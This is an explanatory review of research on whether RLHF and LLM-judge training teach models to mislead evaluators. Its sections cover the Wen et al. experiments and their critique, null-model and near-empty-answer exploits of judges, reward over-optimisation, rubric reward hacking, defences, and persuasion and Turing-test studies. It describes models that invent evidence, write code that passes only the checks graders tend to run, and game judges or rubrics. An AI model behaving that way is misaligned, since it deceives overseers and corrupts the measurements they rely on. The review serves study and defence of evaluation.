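If the training reward has the same weaknesses as human judges, a model that learns to exploit it may also fool people. The human reward would then rise while the true reward stayed the same.

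Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for it. Several people with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

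The researchers used two training rewards for the reading task. A task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest unit tests. This was meant to imitate the human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The imitation was fairly good, with a correlation of 0.59 between the reward and human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

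Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers for the reading task and 20 students for programming, then dropped those who did badly or were careless in a trial. The 35 remaining freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. They could see the passage, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it. The 10 remaining students, who had Python experience, had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

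The evaluators were also paid more for accurate verdicts. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other verdict. On the programming task, they earned from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval rate | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
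|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three setups, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't distort the comparison. With about 100 such questions for each setup, increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

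The other figures show where the extra approvals went. In any test of this kind, the wrong answers that judges approve, as a share of all answers, equal

(approval rate + error rate − correctness) / 2.

In the 100-answer example, this is (75 + 35 − 50) / 2 = 30. The same formula works for changes. With the general reward, wrong approvals rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points and total approvals rose by 9.4, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from approvals of wrong answers.

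The evaluators worked at least as hard when they checked the trained model's answers. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the wrong answers got through

In the reading task, the model often argued better after training. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fallacies subtler. It also invented better evidence. For a question about open-access publishing, it produced long quotations full of economic statistics to support the wrong answer, and one evaluator agreed with the answer because of those statistics.

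The programs had no accompanying argument, so they misled people in other ways. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One program passed four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made mistakes harder to find by reading the code. The model had learned to pass the checks people tend to make, which is closer to exploiting a grader than to arguing well.

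Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". The models therefore became misleading when their reward depended on seeming right, rather than from reinforcement learning as such.

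### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented the training as a standard RLHF pipeline in their 2025 paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. That December, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported serious problems in the code.

In the reading task, the reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the passage, it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each shortened passage contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for about 88% of them.

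The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In effect, the models were learning to defend an answer they had not worked out, like debaters in persuasion experiments who are assigned a side.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not read such long texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

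They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. Their follow-up test doesn't support this. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Something besides the missing text must have contributed to the original result.

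The follow-up doesn't show that the newer model was harmless either. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments improve could still fool more people. Only a human study could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one. They also retrained a model in only one of the three setups.

Wen and colleagues replied at the end of the version of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately gave the reward models flaws to imitate flawed human supervision, but never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real judges with little time cannot check a long article. They also say popular training software commonly shortens texts, and many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this.

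The point about judges is partly reasonable, since people with three minutes can't read the whole passage. But they can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply also doesn't justify hiding the relevant text from the model that has to answer, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid. One commenter on the post objects that the original paper never described its flaws as deliberate, and that later papers cited it as an example of misleading behaviour arising naturally.

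The reading experiment is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. It shows what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and the reward signal cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training.

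The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

People approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers in the reading task, even with the passage in front of them and money at stake. That result also holds despite the flaws in the training, which affect the explanation of how the models became so convincing.

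### Evidence from more ordinary training

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's answers before and after preference training (RLHF). After training, more than 80% of the answers received a perfect rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of questions about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. Perfect ratings and misleading language both became more common, but this doesn't show that the language caused the ratings or that anyone came to believe something false.

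*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two open models through the stages of their training. It took wrong answers that a judge had accepted when it saw only the answer, and measured how often the judge rejected them after reading the model's justification. For Tulu 3.1 on school arithmetic problems, that rate fell from 71.7% before preference training to 60.2% afterwards.

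These judges were language models, and their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of students. The trained model also made fewer mistakes overall, and the remaining ones may have been subtler for reasons unrelated to persuasive writing. The effect is in the same direction as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues but smaller, and it comes from a model trained and released for general use.

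### Do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

A direct way to test the effect of an argument is to show some people an answer with an explanation and other people the answer alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this with five groups of 25 people in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The participants had finished high school and knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry. They judged answers to problems that few of them could have solved, taken from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges.

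Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and was paid $3 plus $0.25 for each correct verdict. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | False trust |
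|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust, but their figures do not support this well. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. People who saw the full reasoning approved almost as many wrong answers as people who saw none (54.0% and 54.2%), and they approved many more right answers. The reasoning therefore seems to have given them some useful information.

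The argument for the answer is closer to what the researchers describe, since it raised approval of both right and wrong answers. But approval of wrong answers rose by only 3.8 points, and each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise could easily be chance. The 7.3-point drop in the group that saw both sides could easily be chance too, and the paper bases its recommendation to show arguments for and against on that drop. The recommendation may still be right, but it needs a larger study.

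A different comparison does suggest that people rely on how convincing an explanation seems. When participants said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they approved the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they said it had not helped, they approved 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. But people who already believed an answer may have been more inclined to call the explanation helpful.

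An explanation probably matters less to people who can check the answer themselves. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems, after testing that they had the necessary skills. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is about four verdicts out of 152, which is too small to show that the working harmed their judgement, but the results do show that it gave them little help.

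These experiments look very different from Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 points. The most likely reason is that the explanations were produced differently. Palod and colleagues used a model's ordinary reasoning or asked a model to write an explanation. Wen and colleagues repeatedly trained their models on a substitute for the judge's approval, which favours whatever the judge tends to miss. The time limits, tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison cannot prove that the training made the difference. But that reason fits the finding that models trained on the true reward misled people much less.

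### Expert judges

Experts may be fooled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating on a standard scale, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

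When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists correctly rated only 19.8% of the mammograms, compared with 79.7% when it was right. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The suggestion was only a rating, so a persuasive argument cannot explain the effect. The radiologists seem to have trusted the source, which had been right ten times in a row. Psychologists call this automation bias. It, rather than persuasion, could explain the result of any study in which people approve a model's wrong answers. It may partly explain why Palod's participants approved 54.2% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation.

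Experts may also skip the checks that would reveal a mistake. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a system that answers questions about academic research. When its answers included full citations, only one of the ten set out to check the citations. Others discovered false ones by accident. The researchers suggest that the specialists had too little time and did not know how often models invent references. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to give higher ratings to dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

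The benefits of a model's advice also depend on who receives it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but made no difference to specialists. Much of this benefit disappeared when the model's output was biased. Less experienced doctors are also less able to recognise when the advice is bad.

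Experts catch many convincing mistakes when their task is to look for them. For *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded models' attempts to prove research-level results. The models almost never reported being stuck and instead gave plausible but incorrect proofs. The graders found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of the solutions. These grades don't provide a false positive rate, because a wrong proof would have counted as correct if every grader had missed its errors.

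None of these studies gave some experts more time than others to judge the same persuasive answers. Wen and colleagues also list the lack of variation in their evaluators' abilities as a limitation. So it is unclear whether an extra hour would remove most of the errors they found or only some. Extra time would probably help most where a judge can check the answer directly, for example by reading the whole passage or running more tests.

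### Correcting an approval rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for it. If A is the approval rate, t the share of right answers that the judge approves, and f the false positive rate, then the share of answers that are actually right is

(A − f) / (t − f).

In the 100-answer example, this gives (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.50, which is correct. The evaluator can estimate t and f from a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.

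The correction fails if the model changes and the evaluator keeps using the old rates. Suppose further training makes the model's wrong answers more convincing, so that f rises from 60% to 80%, while half of its answers are still right. The approval rate rises from 75% to 85%. With the old value of f, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.30, or 83%, so the evaluator would report that accuracy had risen from 50% to 83% when it had not changed. The false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured rose by similar amounts, so evaluators need a new labelled sample for each version of a model.

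The correction is also unreliable when judges can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the group that saw answers without explanations, Palod's participants approved 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, a difference of 6.2 points, so a model with no correct answers would have an approval rate of about 54% and a perfect model about 60%. An error of three points in the approval rate, which is common in small studies, would change the estimate of the model's accuracy by almost 50 points.

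## Can a language model acting as judge be won over without a better answer?

Collecting people's votes on a new model can take weeks or months, so evaluators often use another language model to judge the answers instead. Such a judge is cheap and usually gives the same verdict when it judges the same answers again. But a text that fools it on one question may also fool it on thousands of others.

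### How a language model scores an answer

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this for 805 questions, comparing each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. A judge can also score one answer at a time. MT-Bench asks it for a mark from 1 to 10, and other tests supply a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. If wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 when the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

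R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

In reference matching, the judge sees the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. This should be the easiest kind of judging, because the judge doesn't have to solve the problem.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The noise largely averages out over hundreds of questions, but a model that appeals to one of the judge's biases can raise its score on every question.

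A judge can be very consistent and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it saw the same material again. But it favoured one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often.

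### Answers with no merit

If an answer has no merit, any credit it gets comes from the judge's mistakes. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea by testing null models, which give the same fixed text in response to every question, on three popular benchmarks that all used the same GPT-4 judge. The researchers assumed that the test questions were secret, so they couldn't tailor the text to them.

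*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks: Null Models Achieve High Win Rates* tests "null models", which give the same response to every question. Responses that praised themselves, for instance by claiming to meet every criterion, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A response that confused the judge about which parts of its input were the answers won 76.8%, and an automated search for a more effective version raised this to 86.5%. The best verified model at the time had 57.5%. Null models also scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, about the same as the leading model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the leading model scored 8.96.

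The judge was therefore easily confused, although it was hard to persuade. A person would have seen at once that the text didn't answer the question, so this weakness differs from the one people showed when they approved plausible wrong answers.

A second experiment, reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), began by accident. The researchers were training a model to solve problems, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether its answers matched reference answers. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving the problems and was writing only a stock phrase for introducing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

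The researchers then gave ten near-empty answers, including blank spaces and punctuation marks, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Every acceptance was a mistake, so the acceptance rate was the false positive rate.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one text on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
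| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones on ordinary answers, the usual way to validate it, doesn't show how it will treat unexpected answers. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet it accepted two-thirds of the near-empty answers.

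### Are newer judges harder to fool?

Some familiar biases are weaker in newer judges. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference for either answer position, though GPT-5.4 still favoured one about 58% of the time. Across all 21 judges, an answer's length correlated at most very slightly with the verdict.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length had larger effects when one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of its five judges preferred the longer version, a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. This test is more relevant to exploitation because a model can pad its answers to win.

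Some judges still accept near-empty answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated judges, describes an attack that searches for short texts a particular judge will accept. The attack pushed false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review calls this an upper bound, since more realistic additions to an answer produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. These are open models, and the results may not carry over to the leading commercial judges.

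Current judges also miss ordinary errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted false claims in source documents, had models answer questions from them, and asked GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to check the answers against the original documents. When an answer simply repeated the planted claim, the judges missed the error about 15% of the time. They were no more likely to miss it in answers from their own model, which is some evidence that judges don't favour their own work.

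*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding test, in which a capable model tailors its answers to a particular rubric. The supplied evidence was not enough to answer the questions, so an honest response had to say so. One model wrote a rubric for each question. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer to score as highly as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it alongside an honest one. The rubric counted as exploited if the tailored answer scored at least as well as the honest one and another check found the tailored answer dishonest.

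One question called for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents included no prevention trials and gave no such probability. But the rubric awarded full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. The tailored answer gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. Haiku had applied the rubric as written, so the error came from the model that wrote the rubric.

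Across 150 questions, Opus 5 exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. These rates are uncertain because a language model also decided which answers were dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, Qin and colleagues kept the same answers and scores and changed only that check. The rate rose from 33% to 76% in one case and to 67% in another.

### Training against a judge

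Training a model to win a judge's approval can teach it to exploit the judge's weaknesses even when nobody is looking for them, as happened in the run that collapsed into stock phrases. Usually the answers improve at first, then get worse more gradually than in that run, while the judge's scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

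They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

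Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α mostly sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers the score. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone when d reaches twice its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 2.7 times that value for reinforcement learning.

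Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it still held for up to 60,000. They explain why random error alone is unlikely to produce such a peak. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve the true quality, but by less than the increase in the proxy's score. A fall in true quality suggests that optimisation is finding answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

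Larger proxies and more labelled pairs generally led to better answers. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the comparison covered only two sizes. This doesn't fit the idea that more capable models are always better at exploiting their judges.

Later work extended these results in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so getting rid of the separate reward model doesn't get rid of the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain over the original model is at most

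σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of labelled pairs, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ the spread in true quality. The formula implies that more data helps very slowly. If p is 1 and K is not the limiting factor, doubling the maximum gain from 1,000 labelled pairs would take about eight trillion.

In all three studies, another model supplied the "true" scores (GPT-4 in the 2024 study and a reward model in the other two), so none directly measured what people would think of the answers. Recent experiments with rubrics have the same limitation, but they use much stronger models as the standard.

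Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

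The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answers never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

Even the better judge did not ensure better answers. On medical questions, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding faults. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

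### What does winning show?

A null model's win shows no ability in the model, because the model only returns the same text every time. Any skill belongs to the researchers who wrote the text and ran the search. The win also doesn't show that the text would fool judges in general. The handwritten version won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as judge, but only 2.9% and 0.4% with two Llama 3 models before the researchers tuned it for those judges.

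The model that collapsed into stock phrases did produce its own exploit, but this took very little skill. Without understanding the judge, it only had to write such a phrase occasionally, and training made the phrase more common each time the judge rewarded it.

Opus 5's tailored answers show more skill, because the model had to read an unfamiliar rubric, work out what would earn points and write an answer that a literal-minded grader would accept. This is some evidence that it can predict a judge, but the evidence would be stronger if it had won over a judge without seeing the scoring criteria. The researchers had also told it to maximise its score, so its success doesn't show whether it would do this unprompted.

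Scores are hardest to interpret when a model has been trained against the judge, because a higher score usually reflects both real improvement and exploitation of the judge's weaknesses. Grading the same answers with a different, stronger judge can help separate the two, as long as the judges don't share those weaknesses.

### Which defences work?

Length control is a defence against one bias, the judge's preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses it to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its competitor's. This makes padding less effective, but it helped the null models, whose texts were short. The best one won 76.9% of comparisons before the adjustment and 86.5% after it. The 2024 study of direct methods found that correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation and might even make it worse.

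Showing the judge the two answers in both orders removes the advantage of a favoured position, but the null models' texts worked in either order. Keeping the judge's instructions secret didn't stop them either. When Zheng and colleagues developed their text using reworded instructions, with a Llama 3 model as judge, it still had a 92.1% win rate under the original ones. A filter for unnatural text failed to catch the cheating texts consistently.

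A reference answer doesn't reliably prevent a judge from accepting near-empty answers, since all the judges that did so had one. Hiding the question from the judge helped more. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking judges to reason first and then taking a majority vote lowered the larger Qwen judge's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

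Training the judge on adversarial examples worked very well against near-empty answers. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 that consisted only of an opening sentence, all marked wrong. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained on the full set accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers, and its agreement with people on ordinary answers remained high, at 0.90. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, since training on the original 160,000 examples alone cut the acceptance rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

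Making a judge stricter can also make it reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites one reward model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Better rubrics can remove some exploits. When the rubrics in *ImpossibleRubrics* reflected what the evidence supported, Opus 5 exploited none of the 45 hardest. But someone has to know what such a rubric should contain, which is difficult when the evaluator doesn't know the answer.

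Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a training method that needs fewer resources. They ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones. On science questions, ignoring half the criteria raised the average score that a stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions, the gain was only about two points. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the method, so the method slowed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

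Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

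n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is only about 1.4 for these three. A larger panel has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Agreement among judges is therefore weak protection against an exploit that works on all of them.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. Human checks can also show that a judge was right when it appeared to be wrong. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 cases in which a judge seemed to have flagged a sound answer, and none were false alarms. Some of those answers contained a different error, some were mislabeled, and others were unclear.

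The number of approved answers a person needs to check depends on how common the exploit is. If 10% of them use the exploit, a person who can recognise it has a 96% chance of finding at least one case by reading 30 answers at random. If 1% do, the chance is only 26%, and the person would have to read about 300 answers to reach 95%. It may be more efficient to start with answers on which several judges disagree, since *Checking the Checkers* reports that these were mostly wrong in one set of mathematics problems. But some checks should still be random, because an exploit that fools every judge causes no disagreement.

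## How is the ability to persuade measured apart from being right?

Some tests are meant to find out whether a model can fool or persuade people. A model that wins over the judge has shown the intended capability and passes, even if everything it told the judge was false. The result can mislead when someone treats it as evidence of something else, such as intelligence or knowledge. To separate persuasiveness from correctness, researchers have the same persuader argue for true and false answers and compare how often it succeeds with each.

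### The imitation game

The oldest test of this kind comes from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing proposed this test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?"

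Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark.

In the version of the Turing test that researchers now treat as standard, a person and a machine both try to convince an interrogator that they are human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games, played in 2025 by students and paid online participants. The interrogator chatted with both on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person.

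| System | Instructions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The minimal instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background about the game. The persona instructions also told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

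A machine passes if interrogators can't pick out the human more often than chance. But interrogators who guessed at random would pass any machine, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Its low win rate shows that the interrogators could spot a poor imitation. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it over the actual human significantly more than 50% of the time.

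In a second study, every game lasted 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

### What does passing show?

Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes three reactions to results like these. Some people take passing as a sign of intelligence, some accept that a model has passed but not that this shows intelligence, and some deny that any language model has passed.

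*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) is in the last group. It used a three-player game with no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin suspects that short time limits explain the earlier passes. The 15-minute games are evidence that time limits aren't the whole explanation. The study also predates GPT-4.5, and the persona alone doubled that model's win rate, so differences in the models and their instructions could account for much of the disagreement.

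The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, accepts that the systems have improved but calls the test a measure of "human gullibility". He compares them to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and changed the subject when it was out of its depth. Its creator called its 2014 victory in a Turing test a milestone. Marcus regards the persona given to the newer systems as a similar trick, and says that without it, ChatGPT lost to ELIZA. This last point is weak because GPT-4o and ELIZA never played each other, and the difference between their scores, 21% and 23%, could easily be chance.

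Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't win by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person it's compared with at least half the time.

One interrogator picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. If that idea is wrong, a trick that fits it can seem more human than an ordinary person's conversation. The human witnesses also had no coaching on what sort of character to play.

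Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. Turing had expected this, and wrote that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid exposure. Because the test rewards a machine for hiding what it knows, it is a poor measure of the machine's knowledge.

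In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models". Johnson reports that four academics at the same university believe human-level general intelligence has already arrived. They may be right, but the win rates do little to support this belief. The win rates are good evidence that a model can pass for a stranger in a short chat. They set only a lower bound on that skill, since an evaluator who had tried only the minimal instructions would have concluded that GPT-4.5 could not pass.

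### Persuaders who argue for an assigned answer

In the imitation game, the machine always defends the same false claim, so the results can't show whether being right would have helped. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had persuaders argue for both right and wrong answers. (Many people cite an earlier version of this study under the name of another of its authors, Schoenegger.)

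Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the persuader's advice might not be helpful.

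People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |
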